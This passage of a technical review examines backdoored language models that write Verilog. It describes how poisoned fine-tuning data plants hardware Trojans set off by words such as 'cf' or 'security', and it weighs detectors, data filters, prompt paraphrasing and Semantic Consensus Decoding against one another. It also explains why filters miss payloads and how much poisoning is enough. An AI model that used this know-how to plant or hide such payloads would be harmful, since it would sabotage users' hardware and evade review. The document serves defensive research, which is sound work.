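Each rule would expose its payload however rare the activation condition was, as long as the solver could complete the proof. However, a rule against unrequested grants would miss the arbiter payload. If the engineer uses the same model to write both the circuit and the rules, the rule that would expose the payload may be missing.

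A solver may be unable to check a large design fully, so engineers sometimes check only the first few dozen or few hundred clock cycles after a reset. A check limited to 100 cycles would miss the Trojan that Thorat and colleagues put in the processor. Detecting a leak of secret data also requires a different kind of rule, such as one requiring that a public output stay the same when only the secret changes. Even this rule would not catch leaks through power consumption, which the RTL does not describe.

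### Payloads that leave every output correct

A slow adder that computes correct sums passes all of these functional checks, and equivalence checking would even prove that it computes the same function as a faster one. Mankali and colleagues make the same point with their adder example and call for evaluations that also measure performance.

Synthesis reports provide the timing figures needed to distinguish the two adders. If each column of a ripple-carry adder delays the carry by two gates, the longest path is about 8 gate delays for 4 bits and 128 for 64 bits. The delay of a tree-structured carry-lookahead adder grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits, so the difference is small in the 4-bit example but large in a processor.

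A slow adder may not trigger a warning, because the timing report compares the longest delay with the target clock period, and the adder passes if the target is loose. A ripple-carry adder would look like the better design on area alone, because it usually needs fewer gates. The engineer has to compare both delay and area with those of a known good adder synthesised with the same settings and cell library.

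Circuit area is also a weak test for small Trojans. In the circuits that Xiao, Xu and colleagues used, Trojans made up 340 of the 49,124 gates, or 0.69%. Two Trojan-free designs for the same specification could easily differ by more than that.

The covert register adds almost nothing to delay or area, so finding it requires a different approach. It has no connection to an output, so an engineer can trace backwards from the outputs and list every signal the trace does not reach. The payload also relies on an instruction that tells the synthesis tool to keep a signal, so the engineer can list all such instructions in the code. Some results will be harmless, such as signals kept for debugging, but in a small generated module the list should be short enough to read.

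### How accurate Trojan detectors are

Other detectors look for more varied patterns and usually learn them from examples. Thorat and colleagues turn RTL into a graph of how data flows between signals and classify the graph with a neural network. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) passes the code through a language model fine-tuned on RTL, averages the model's internal vectors, and gives a compressed version of the average to a classifier. Whitten and colleagues, like Xiao, Xu and colleagues, instead examine individual gates after synthesis. The best-known inputs to these gate-level detectors are simple structural measurements, such as the number of gates between a given gate and the nearest output.

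| Detector | Examines | Trojans found | False alarms per 1,000 clean items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrojanLoC | RTL modules | 99–100% | About 40 to 80 |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly by Xiao, Wang and colleagues | RTL modules | 94% | About 40 |
| TROJAN-GUARD | RTL designs | 92.3% | About 45 |
| Boosted trees, tested by Whitten and colleagues | Gates | 69.4% | About 5 |
| Boosted trees, tested by Xiao, Xu and colleagues on familiar circuits | Gates | 93.7% | 1.1 |
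| The same detector on unfamiliar circuits | Gates | 54.9% | 7.4 |

The false-alarm figures for the three RTL detectors are calculated from their published precision and recall. Both papers report precision of about 98% or 99%, but precision can be high even when false alarms are frequent if most modules contain Trojans. About 80% of the modules in the TrojanLoC dataset do, so a detector that flagged every module would have a precision of 80% and an F1 score of 0.89. TrojanSAINT, an older detector that Xiao, Wang and colleagues included for comparison, had an F1 score of 0.88.

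Real designs should contain far fewer Trojans than benchmarks do. If one module in 1,000 had a Trojan and the detector flagged 4% of the clean ones, an engineer would investigate about 40 false alarms for each Trojan found. The same detector would then have a precision of about 2%.

TROJAN-GUARD's figures are also uncertain because its dataset has only 51 designs, 11 of them clean. Each test set had two clean designs, so one false alarm meant a 50% false-alarm rate in that test.

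At gate level, Whitten and colleagues found 50 of 72 Trojan gates in a test set of 11,392 gates, with 54 false alarms. At the same rate, a design with a million gates would produce about 4,700 false alarms. A random forest they also tested halved the false alarms to 27 but found only 38 of the Trojan gates. One correct alarm can lead an engineer to the rest of a Trojan, so the random forest could be the more practical choice.

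The drop in detector performance on unfamiliar circuits is probably the most important result for generated RTL. Trust-Hub contains several versions of the same circuits, each with a different Trojan. If some versions are in the training data and others are in the test data, the detector is tested on clean logic almost identical to its training data, which can raise its score. Xiao, Xu and colleagues found that all but two of the 46,628 clean gates in circuits with several versions shared a name with a gate in another version. When they removed every version of the tested circuit from the training data, the F1 score of the boosted trees fell from 0.946 to 0.464.

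They tested only five groups of circuits and warn against generalising from so few. Results also varied widely between groups. Depending on the method, their detectors found 92% to 100% of the Trojan gates in one unfamiliar circuit but only 11% to 20% in another. Still, performance fell in every group for both tree-based methods, and a module newly written by a model will often be unfamiliar to a detector.

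Similar overlap may have improved the TrojanLoC results. Xiao, Wang and colleagues started with about 4,000 clean designs and had GPT-4.1 make four Trojan versions of each. If they divided the modules at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, nearly every test module had a close variant in the training data. GPT-4.1 also wrote all the Trojans, so the classifier could have learned some of its coding patterns. The researchers removed revealing comments and variable names to reduce this risk.

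Some results on new circuits are better. Whitten and colleagues cite SALTY, a detector based on a graph neural network, which found 98.47% of Trojan gates and cleared 98.14% of harmless gates in groups of circuits left out of its training data. At those rates, only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct in a test set like that of Whitten and colleagues, which has 157 harmless gates for each Trojan gate. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) argues that Trojans written in RTL keep recognisable patterns after synthesis, and that a tool can find these patterns by tracing signals through the circuit.

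*Robust Hardware Trojan Detection* and *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) report that small changes to a circuit and Trojans adapted to avoid detection can both weaken such detectors.

No structural detector can point to a malicious part of the slow adder, because every gate in it helps to calculate the sum.

### What a human reviewer can add

A reviewer can compare the code with the circuit's purpose, which none of the automatic checks does directly. In RTL-Breaker's FIFO, the payload is a special case for one byte value that was not in the request. A reviewer who asked why each fixed value was in the code would find it quickly. This is harder in a large controller, where the specification may contain hundreds of fixed addresses and command codes.

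Detectors can show the reviewer where to start. TrojanLoC gives each line of code a suspicion score, and Xiao, Wang and colleagues report that Trojan lines consistently appear in the top 3% to 5%, which is three to six lines in an average module of about 110. However, their F1 scores imply that roughly a quarter of the lines in the test set belonged to Trojans, so the top three to six lines could contain only a small part of a typical Trojan. A two-line payload would be much smaller than the Trojans in this test.

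A gate-level alarm takes more work to follow up because the reviewer must first trace the suspicious gate back to the code, and Xiao, Wang and colleagues note that one RTL statement can become thousands of gates. The reviewer also needs to know why the detector flagged the gate. Whitten and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP, two common methods for explaining a classifier's decisions, and found that the methods agreed only moderately on which measurements mattered for a given gate (an average rank correlation of 0.30). Whitten and colleagues suggest explanations that refer to the circuit itself, such as an unusually large number of inputs feeding logic near an output, because an engineer can check these against the design.

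## Screening training data before fine-tuning

Developers can also look for poisoned data before training a model by checking each specification–code pair and leaving out the suspicious ones. This does not help a company that downloads a finished model, which is the situation RTLGuard addresses.

### Simple filters

Syntax checks miss any payload written in valid Verilog. Removing duplicates looks more promising because a backdoor depends on repetition, but deduplication usually compares whole files, and the repeated part can be very small. If two unrelated 110-line modules share only a two-line payload, they have 2 of 218 distinct lines (0.9%) in common, far too few for a filter to treat them as copies. An attacker who poisons many versions of one module is more likely to be caught, but can have a language model rewrite each version, as Mankali and colleagues did. A developer could instead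 search for short fragments that recur in otherwise unrelated modules. This would probably find the covert register, but it would also flag many ordinary clock and reset lines.

Simulation removes much more data. Yang and colleagues discarded more than half of RTLCoder's pairs this way. Simulation would reject a payload that disrupts normal operation, but it would always pass the covert register and could easily miss a payload triggered by a particular value. A testbench with 20 random inputs has only a 7.5% chance of including a given 8-bit value.

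Deleting comments targets a possible trigger instead of bad code, but it also makes the model less accurate. RTL-Breaker reports that training without comments worsened pass@1 by a factor of 1.62, so a model that would have scored 40% with comments would score about 25% without them. Comments probably help a model learn which English phrases go with which code. The two backdoors that Mankali and colleagues scored lowered pass@1 by at most 5%, far less than this defence did.

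Deleting comments would stop only one of the five kinds of trigger in RTL-Breaker. The others are in requests, names and code structures, which a developer cannot simply delete. Mankali and colleagues would prefer a tool that removes only the comments containing triggers, but they leave building one to future work.

### How SafeTune screens a dataset

SafeTune, which Rezakhani and colleagues released in April 2026, examines both halves of each training pair. It assumes the developer has the whole dataset but no golden references or testbenches.

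The part that handles the English prompts has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes five versions of each prompt that ask for the same circuit.
2. A text-embedding model, GTE-large, turns each version p into z(p), a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. XGBoost, a regressor made of 100 small decision trees, estimates a risk score r̂(p) from those numbers.
4. SafeTune keeps the version with the lowest estimated risk, p* = arg min r̂(pₖ).

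The regressor learns from example prompts that already have a risk score r between 0 and 1, by minimising the sum of (r − r̂(p))², where r̂(p) is the score it predicts for prompt p. SafeTune derives the example scores from signs in the text, such as Trojan-related words, suspicious numeric conditions and phrases that look like triggers, rather than from expert ratings. This part of SafeTune never rejects a training pair and only changes its wording.

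The other part parses the code of each design into a data-flow graph, in which the nodes are signals and operations, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first supplies data to the second. For a module that sets y to a AND b, the graph has four nodes, with edges from a and b to the AND operation and from the operation to y. RTL-Breaker's memory payload would add a node that compares the address with a constant and another that chooses between the stored value and the wrong one.

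A graph neural network then describes each node with a list of numbers and updates the list using those of the node's neighbours. SafeTune's network has two layers, so it does this twice, and each node's numbers reflect its surroundings up to two steps away. From all the nodes together, the network estimates the probability s that the design contains a Trojan. SafeTune rejects the training pair if

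s ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more Trojans but discards more clean designs. Rezakhani and colleagues do not state the value they used.

SafeTune also has a defence for when the model is in use. ChatGPT-5.1 paraphrases each request before it reaches the model, to try to remove wording that could be a trigger without changing which circuit is requested.

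### What filtering and paraphrasing each achieved

The researchers set aside 1,000 pairs to train the detectors and another 1,000 to fine-tune the models, then tested the models on 125 prompts meant to produce Trojans. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with each defence, overall and for each of the five kinds of design:

| Model | Defence | Overall | UART | PIC | AES | RSA | SRAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
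| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | None | 94% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Filtering of training data | 91% | 100% | 76% | 88% | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Paraphrasing of user prompts | 37% | 36% | 80% | 28% | 12% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Both | 33% | 20% | 72% | 28% | 28% | 16% |
| CodeLlama-13B | None | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| CodeLlama-13B | Filtering of training data | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% | 80% |
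| CodeLlama-13B | Paraphrasing of user prompts | 40% | 16% | 72% | 36% | 20% | 64% |
| CodeLlama-13B | Both | 37% | 20% | 64% | 36% | 32% | 32% |

Nearly all of the protection came from paraphrasing the users' prompts, and filtering did almost nothing. Filtering alone reduced successful attacks from 118 to 113 for Qwen and from 119 to 118 for CodeLlama. These counts assume 25 prompts per design, which fits the per-design figures because they are all multiples of 4%.

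Rezakhani and colleagues describe filtering and paraphrasing as complementary defences, but the per-design results give only limited support for this. For paraphrasing alone, the five designs average 40.8% for Qwen and 41.6% for CodeLlama, which differs slightly from the reported overall figures. In the per-design results, adding the filter to paraphrasing reduced successful attacks from 51 to 41 for Qwen and from 52 to 46 for CodeLlama. The entire reduction came from the memory designs (SRAM), where the two models' combined total fell from 28 to 12. On the other four designs, the total was 75 out of 200 with and without the filter.

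On RSA designs, the two defences together did worse than paraphrasing alone. The attack success rate rose from 12% to 28% for Qwen and from 20% to 32% for CodeLlama. These are increases of only four and three prompts, so they could be due to chance, though both models changed in the same direction.

Filtering did not noticeably harm ordinary performance. CodeLlama's pass@1 on VerilogEval fell from 32.6% to 32.0%, and Qwen's stayed at 37.1%. Qwen's pass@5 and pass@10 were also the same to one decimal place, which would be surprising for two models trained on substantially different data. The paper does not report pass@1 with paraphrased prompts, so it is unknown how much the more effective defence harms ordinary performance.

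### Why filtering may have achieved so little

Rezakhani and colleagues conclude that filtering must be combined with other defences, but they do not establish why it failed. Any explanation is conjecture because they do not report the precision, recall or false-alarm rate of either detector, the number of rejected pairs, or the share of Trojans in the fine-tuning data.

One possibility is that too many poisoned pairs survived. If a share ρ of the data is poisoned, and a filter removes a share R of the poisoned pairs and a share F of the clean ones, the new poisoning rate is

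ρ′ = ρ(1 − R) / [ρ(1 − R) + (1 − ρ)(1 − F)]

A filter that removes 90% of the poisoned pairs and 5% of the clean ones would reduce a poisoning rate of 5% to about 0.6%. But if half the pairs were poisoned, the same filter would leave a rate of 9.5%, well above the 5% that was enough for a simple payload in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The remaining poisoned pairs would matter even more if the clean data contained few circuits of the same kind, as may have been true of the PIC designs.

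The risk scores are another likely weakness, because the regressor is trained to reproduce a score that comes largely from keywords. It is therefore unlikely to learn triggers that its designers did not think of. An unusual signal name such as "writefifo" might score no higher than any other name. If the keywords included words like "secure", they would also penalise clean prompts.

Rewriting the prompts could also backfire when the graph network misses a Trojan. SafeTune would then pair the malicious code with a safer-looking prompt, which would teach the model to write the payload in response to an innocent request. This might explain the RSA results as well. Paraphrasing a user's request removes trigger-like wording, which would make the request more similar to the rewritten training prompts and so more likely to produce the payloads that the graph network missed.

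It is less clear that the small number of original Trojans explains the failure. The dataset contains an average of about 36 versions of each of the 70 originals. Rezakhani and colleagues used separate samples for training the detectors, fine-tuning the models and testing, but they do not say whether versions of the same original were kept together. If they were not, the graph network could have learned to recognise Trojans it had already seen in other versions. The clean samples also came from a different collection, RTL++, so the network could have learned to recognise encryption circuits instead of Trojans. Both shortcuts should have made the filter perform better in this experiment than on new data, which makes the poor result more surprising. They also mean that a good result would have been weak evidence that the filter could detect unfamiliar Trojans. The TrojanLoC dataset, built by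 Xiao and colleagues, avoids the second shortcut by pairing each clean design with Trojan versions of the same design.

Another possible explanation is that some test prompts described the malicious behaviour, perhaps by specifying a special output for a certain input value. A model with no backdoor would then write the payload by following the prompt. Filtering the training data could not prevent this, but removing suspicious wording from the prompt could, which matches the pattern in the table. The experiment has no control that would rule this explanation out.

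One more test would narrow down the explanations. The researchers know which samples contain Trojans, so they could remove them all, fine-tune the models on the rest, and run the same 125 prompts. If the ASR fell close to zero, the filter must have let too many of them through. If it stayed high, the problem would be the prompts or the way Trojans were counted, and a better filter would not have helped.

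### Screens tested on other kinds of code

The closest evidence on the error rates of data screens comes from a study of Python code. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested three methods on 1,200 descriptions paired with code. The poisoned pairs had no trigger. Each had an ordinary description, but its secure code had been replaced with an insecure version that did the same job.

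Of the three screening methods, the static analysis tool Semgrep worked best. With 60 poisoned pairs in the set, it found 35 and flagged 80 clean ones. The spectral signatures method looks for examples lying far out along the main directions of variation in a model's internal representations. At the same poisoning rate, it found at best 28% of the poisoned pairs, with about six false alarms for each one found. Activation clustering, which sorts those representations into two groups, was unstable even on clean data, where one version flagged 61% of the examples.

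Semgrep's result probably would not hold for Verilog, where harmful logic seldom matches a recognisable pattern. The other two methods might do better against a backdoor, because the poisoned examples share a trigger. Improta describes earlier results on code with triggers as moderately successful.

DePA, a method described in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2025), looks for dead code, meaning lines that have no effect on what a program does. The covert register is a close hardware equivalent. DePA deletes each line of a file in turn and uses a code model to measure the perplexity of what is left. Perplexity is high when text is hard for the model to predict. A line gets a high score if deleting it makes the rest much easier to predict, and DePA flags any line whose score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the file's average.

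In four Python datasets with 5% of the files poisoned, DePA had an average F1 score of 0.28, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for ONION, an older method that scores single words. Flagging every file would give an F1 of about 0.10, so ONION was barely useful. DePA was clearly better, but if it found every poisoned file, an F1 of 0.28 would still mean about five false alarms per poisoned file. When Tsai and colleagues searched for dead code that DePA would overlook, its F1 on one dataset fell to 0.19.

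DePA processed about 88 files a minute. At that speed, screening the 87,000 examples used to train CodeV-R1 would take more than 16 hours, and could take longer still because Verilog modules are often longer than the short programs in these tests. A developer could reasonably spend that time once per dataset, but checking thousands of false alarms by hand would take far more effort.

CodeGarrison, a detector described in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025), learns to recognise poisoned code from its embeddings. Its accuracy was between 90.3% and 95.5% on four poisoning techniques. If 120 of 12,000 training pairs were poisoned, a detector that was right 93% of the time on both clean and poisoned pairs would find about 112 of the poisoned pairs but also flag about 830 clean ones.

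### Gradients and influence functions

Some methods use the gradient of the loss to see what a training example would do to the model, instead of looking for odd text. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate it for one example at a time, using only the matrix that produces the model's output. They break the gradient into separate directions of change and measure the strength σ of each of the 16 strongest. The score is the normalised entropy of these strengths:

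H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16, where pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. The idea is that a clean example mostly reinforces one familiar pattern, while a poisoned example must teach both the normal task and the link from trigger to payload, which spreads its gradient over more directions. GradSentry sets a threshold in the gap between the low and high values of H and rejects examples above it.

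The researchers tested it on question answering with Llama-2-7B, usually with 10% of the examples poisoned. It found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and models trained on the remaining data had an ASR of 0%. It also flagged clean examples. On WebQA, one of the four datasets, its F1 of about 70% to 73% implies that 42% to 46% of the examples it flagged were clean. Removing them did little harm to the model's accuracy there, but it might do more harm when a developer has only a small Verilog dataset.

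GraCeFul, an older gradient method in the same comparison, missed about one in nine poisoned examples on WebQA, but the backdoor still failed completely. So a filter does not have to be perfect, at least for that task. This makes SafeTune's result look worse. It suggests that either SafeTune's detectors missed much more, or something other than Trojans that got past the filter kept its attack success rate high.

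It is unclear whether GradSentry would work on RTL. It was tested on a single payload, a misleading sentence with a link added to the end of an answer. The covert register is similarly uniform, but a Trojan that fits its circuit would vary from design to design. General models also know less Verilog than English, so clean Verilog may not just reinforce familiar patterns, and its gradients could be spread out too.

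Influence functions estimate how the trained weights would move if training had given one example z slightly more importance:

Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ε is the extra importance, ∇L(z) is the gradient for that example, and H is now the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For a model with seven billion weights, H would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) apply the method to code models with three to seven billion weights in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*. For each prompt, they measure how far the weights would have to move to accommodate the code the model writes. They then compare the results for a batch of prompts with those for a batch known to be harmless.

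Quinzan and colleagues tested a detector for user prompts that would lead a model to write insecure software. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.98 when the share of malicious prompts was moderate or high. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result shows that influence can be a useful signal for code, but the study did not test whether the detector could find poison in training data.

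Developers can also use influence to trace a harmful output back to the training examples most responsible for it. This could help a company that has found one Trojan in generated RTL and still has its dataset. In tests on general language models, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions identified poisoned examples well when there was one trigger, but became much less accurate as the number of triggers grew. Simply comparing the model's internal representations of the output and the training examples stayed more accurate. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) combines representations with gradients. It traced harmful outputs to 250 harmful examples among 5,000 with nearly 100% precision, while most purely gradient-based methods did poorly. These methods can be used only after someone has noticed a bad output, and there appear to be no published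 tests of them on RTL.

Another approach is to build a safe dataset instead of cleaning an unsafe one. Fu and Guo propose generating designs from formal specifications that include security rules, so that a tool guarantees the properties of each training example. They also suggest learning from successive versions of real designs, including bug fixes. They give no results, and a formal guarantee covers only the rules that someone thought to write. Still, the approach would give developers more reason to trust an example than the filters do, because passing a filter shows only that a detector didn't flag the example.

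## Blocking the prompt trigger while code is being generated

A company that downloads or rents a finished model cannot screen its training data, but it controls the prompts that its engineers send. If the trigger never reaches the model, or has little effect on the tokens the model generates, the backdoor stays inactive. The company does not need to know what the trigger is, or even whether the model has a backdoor.

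Yang and colleagues compared three older defences of this kind with their own method, Semantic Consensus Decoding (SCD), which they released in February 2026. The older defences only edit the prompt, while SCD also changes how the model chooses each token.

### Deleting or rewording parts of the prompt

ONION deletes words that look out of place. As *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) explains, the idea is that a trigger word makes a sentence less fluent. A small language model calculates the perplexity of the whole prompt, p₀, and then the perplexity pᵢ of the prompt without word i. The word's suspicion score is

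fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

If a prompt has a perplexity of 200 with the token "cf" and 90 without it, then "cf" scores 110. Deleting a word that belongs in the sentence usually makes the text harder to predict, which gives a negative score. ONION normally deletes any word that scores above a threshold, but Yang and colleagues always deleted either the highest-scoring word or the top five.

ONION works less well when the trigger appears several times, because deleting one copy leaves the text almost as odd as before. *UOR* (2023) suggests this is why its own repeated triggers resisted the method. ONION also works poorly against triggers that read naturally. In tests on such triggers, *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) found that it missed far more than it caught.

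The other two defences reword the whole prompt. For back-translation, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English. For paraphrasing, they told GPT-5 to assume the prompt was unsafe and rewrite it as a safe one.

They tested every defence on the poisoned seven-billion-weight versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder described earlier, with the covert register as the payload and a trigger in every prompt. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates (ASR) on VerilogEval for each trigger:

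| Defence | "cf", three times | "Make sure the code is correct." | "security" | ASR, VerilogEval | ASR, ResBench | Pass@1, VerilogEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.2 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 92.9 | 41.2 |
| ONION, one word | 89.3 | 66.9 | 85.7 | 80.6 | 55.6 | 38.5 |
| ONION, five words | 36.3 | 65.0 | 79.5 | 60.3 | 11.9 | 35.3 |
| Back-translation | 51.5 | 68.2 | 86.1 | 68.6 | 48.0 | 42.5 |
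| Paraphrasing | 12.4 | 10.0 | 49.4 | 23.9 | 13.3 | 40.0 |
| SCD | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 43.8 |

Deleting one word had almost no effect on the trigger "cf", because two copies remained. Deleting five words worked better but also removed useful ones, and pass@1 fell by about six percentage points, or nine of VerilogEval's 156 problems. Losing a number or a "not" from a specification can change the whole circuit.

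ONION did much better on ResBench, whose prompts are far shorter. Deleting five words stopped the trigger "security" completely on ResBench, but its ASR on VerilogEval stayed at 79.5%. Yang and colleagues explain that a trigger makes up more of a short prompt and so stands out more. Specifications for real designs tend to be long, so the VerilogEval result is probably the better guide to how ONION would perform in practice.

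Back-translation barely affected the trigger "security", which has a direct equivalent in Chinese and comes back as the same word or a closely related one. Pass@1 for this trigger was slightly higher than with no defence, perhaps because GPT-5 made some prompts clearer.

Paraphrasing was the best of the older defences on VerilogEval, but about half of the attacks triggered by "security" still succeeded, often because GPT-5 replaced the word with a synonym that also activated the backdoor. The instruction may have made this worse, since asking for a safe prompt could encourage GPT-5 to use words such as "safe". The test may therefore underestimate paraphrasing, though Rezakhani and colleagues also found an ASR of 37% to 40% after paraphrasing in the SafeTune experiments. Paraphrasing can also harm the specification. On ResBench, it lowered CodeLlama's average pass@1 from 51.2% to 43.5%, a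 loss of about four of the 56 problems.

Paraphrasing with GPT-5 sends every specification to an outside company. A design house that runs its own model to keep its designs private would have to paraphrase with a local model instead, and the results might differ.

### How SCD combines two prompts

SCD begins with an extractor, a small language model with 0.6 billion weights that shortens a specification to its functional requirements. It should keep details such as widths, timing, inputs and outputs, and drop comments on style or quality, so that "Design an efficient 4-bit shift register with async reset" becomes "4-bit shift register with async reset". This step relies on the earlier hypothesis that attackers prefer non-functional wording for their triggers.

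To train the extractor, two experienced Verilog engineers shortened 100 specifications by hand. GPT-4o then shortened the rest of the filtered RTLCoder set, with the three most similar hand-made examples in each prompt. GPT-5 graded the results, and about 9,600 were good enough to keep. Training took about 20 minutes.

The main model then works from two prompts in parallel, one with the full specification and one with the shortened version. Both include the same module header, which names the circuit and lists its inputs and outputs. Before writing each token, the model produces a vector of scores for each prompt, with one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score makes a token more likely. If l_full is the vector from the full prompt, l_key the vector from the short one, and V the vocabulary size, their root-mean-square difference is

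D = √[(1/V) Σ (l_full,i − l_key,i)²]

SCD combines the vectors as

l = l_key + exp(−βD)(l_full − l_key)

where β is a setting that controls the strength of the defence, normally 1.5. The model chooses the next token from l and adds it to the code in both prompts, then repeats the process.

If the two vectors are nearly the same, D is close to 0, the exponential factor is close to 1, and the model behaves as usual. If they differ greatly, the factor is close to 0 and the model follows the short prompt, which should not contain the trigger.

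Suppose that the token that would begin the payload scores 12 with the full prompt and 2 with the short one, and that a sound alternative scores 9 with both. Without SCD, the payload token scores higher, by 12 to 9. If D is 2, the factor is exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the payload token's combined score falls to 2.5, well below the sound token's 9. If D is only 0.2, the factor is 0.74 and the payload token scores 9.4, which is still above 9. The defence therefore depends on D being large when the payload would begin. If SCD fails at that point, the start of the payload becomes part of the code in both prompts, and the model may well complete the payload with either prompt.

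Yang and colleagues describe a defender who can reach the model only through an inference interface. SCD needs the complete score vectors for both prompts at every step and control over which token comes next, which is more than most such interfaces provide. Many hosted services return only text or the scores of a few likely tokens, so SCD is mainly an option for a company that runs the model itself.

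SCD's running time is modest. On one RTX 4090 graphics processor, the extractor takes 0.05 to 0.2 seconds per specification, and a seven-billion-weight model then writes 512 tokens in about 1.5 seconds. Yang and colleagues do not give the time without SCD, so it is unclear how much time SCD adds. They call the overhead constant for all model sizes because the extractor stays the same, but the main model also has to process a second prompt, which takes longer as the model grows.

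### How well SCD worked

On VerilogEval, SCD reduced the average ASR to 2.16%, compared with 23.93% for paraphrasing. Most of this advantage came from the trigger "security", where about half of the attacks succeeded against paraphrasing and fewer than 1% succeeded against SCD. On ResBench, SCD's whole advantage came from "security", since the main results show the same average ASR for both defenses with the other two triggers (2.4% for "cf" and 1.8% for the sentence).

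SCD also kept the ASR low across different poisoning rates and model sizes. On VerilogEval with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it reduced the average ASR to 1.50% when 1% of the training data was poisoned and to 4.70% when 10% was. Across Qwen models from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the average stayed between about 3% and 4%.

SCD's average ASR on ResBench is 1.39% in the paper's main results, but about 2.6% in the table that varies β, at the default of 1.5. The difference comes from CodeLlama, whose figures in the main results match those for β = 2.5. At the default, CodeLlama's ASR on ResBench is 4.76%, not 1.19%. With the default figures, SCD is still far ahead of the other defences overall, but it does slightly worse than paraphrasing on ResBench with "cf".

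A more serious problem is that CodeLlama's VerilogEval results with SCD cannot come from all 156 prompts, because 6.82% of 156 is not close to a whole number. They fit 132 prompts for "cf" and 84 for each of the other triggers, while the results without SCD fit the full 156. The paper does not explain this difference. If the model or the defence failed on the missing prompts, the true ASR could be higher than reported. The DeepSeek and Qwen results fit all 156 prompts and average 1.7%, so the main finding does not depend on CodeLlama.

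Yang and colleagues report that SCD improved pass@1 over an unpoisoned model by 8.90 points for CodeLlama, 0.21 for DeepSeek-Coder and 2.99 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The CodeLlama gain probably comes largely from using a different set of problems. Compared with the poisoned models without a defence, SCD raised DeepSeek-Coder's pass@1 from 41.88% to 42.52% and lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's from 45.94% to 44.66%. These are changes of one or two problems, so SCD seems to have had little effect on quality.

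Yang and colleagues set out to measure quality on clean inputs, but they do not report pass@1 for SCD on prompts without a trigger, and nearly all of a company's prompts would be of this kind. Quality on these prompts is unlikely to be much worse, since the full and short prompts would be more alike, but a company should measure it before adopting the method.

### Choosing β, and a simpler alternative

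A larger β makes the model follow the short prompt more closely. These are the averages on VerilogEval over the three triggers:

| β | ASR, CodeLlama | ASR, DeepSeek-Coder | ASR, Qwen2.5-Coder | Pass@1, CodeLlama | Pass@1, DeepSeek-Coder | Pass@1, Qwen2.5-Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no defence) | 88.89% | 86.54% | 92.09% | 35.90% | 41.88% | 45.94% |
| 0.5 | 87.55% | 0.00% | 79.91% | 42.57% | 42.31% | 44.87% |
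| 1.0 | 43.94% | 0.00% | 19.87% | 43.11% | 42.31% | 44.66% |
| 1.5 | 3.07% | 0.00% | 3.42% | 44.16% | 42.52% | 44.66% |
| 2.0 | 0.76% | 0.00% | 0.64% | 42.97% | 41.67% | 43.38% |
| 3.0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% | 42.61% | 42.19% | 43.59% |

CodeLlama's pass@1 rises by almost seven points between β = 0 and β = 0.5, although the ASR barely changes. A defence too weak to stop the payload is unlikely to have improved the circuits that much. The rise occurs where the number of prompts also appears to change, which is further reason to doubt the 8.90-point gain.

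The right β depends on the model. A setting of 0.5 was enough for DeepSeek-Coder but almost useless for CodeLlama. Yang and colleagues chose 1.5 after seeing results on the same benchmarks they used to judge the method. A company with an unfamiliar model has no known trigger to tune against, so it would do better to start at 2.5 or 3. Those settings lowered these models' pass@1 by only about a point compared with the default.

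The results at β = 3 also suggest a simpler defence. At that setting, the model must be following the short prompt almost entirely wherever the scores from the two prompts differ much. A company could skip the scores and send the model only the extracted requirements, which would work with any hosted service and need no second pass. Yang and colleagues reject this because harmless descriptive words can provide useful guidance, but they do not report testing it. Their figures for large β suggest that leaving out those words would do little harm.

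### How reliable the extractor is

Two engineers checked the extractor on 100 specifications from the two benchmarks. They rated 80% of the extractions complete, 17% partial and 3% failed. Some failures involved wording that may or may not be functional, such as "efficient implementation", which might imply a real constraint on the circuit.

Partial extractions include two kinds of error. The extractor may leave in non-functional text, which may let a trigger survive, or it may drop a functional detail. In the second case, the two score vectors will diverge where that detail matters, and SCD will suppress the detail as though it were a trigger. For example, if the extractor dropped the word "asynchronous", the model might write a synchronous reset. A testbench would usually catch this, so the stable pass@1 shows that such errors were not common enough to do much harm.

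High values of β give a better idea of how often triggers survived extraction. With the sentence trigger, Qwen still wrote the payload for 2 of the 156 VerilogEval prompts at both β = 2 and β = 3. The extractor probably left the sentence in those two prompts, since raising β did not help.

The extractor may remove triggers so reliably partly because of which triggers were chosen. Yang and colleagues call it trigger-agnostic, but the four examples they print contain the three triggers used in the tests: "security", "cf" and "Make sure the code is correct." They do not say whether the training data included these examples or others like them. If it did, the extractor had learned to delete the same triggers it was tested on, and it might do less well with unfamiliar ones.

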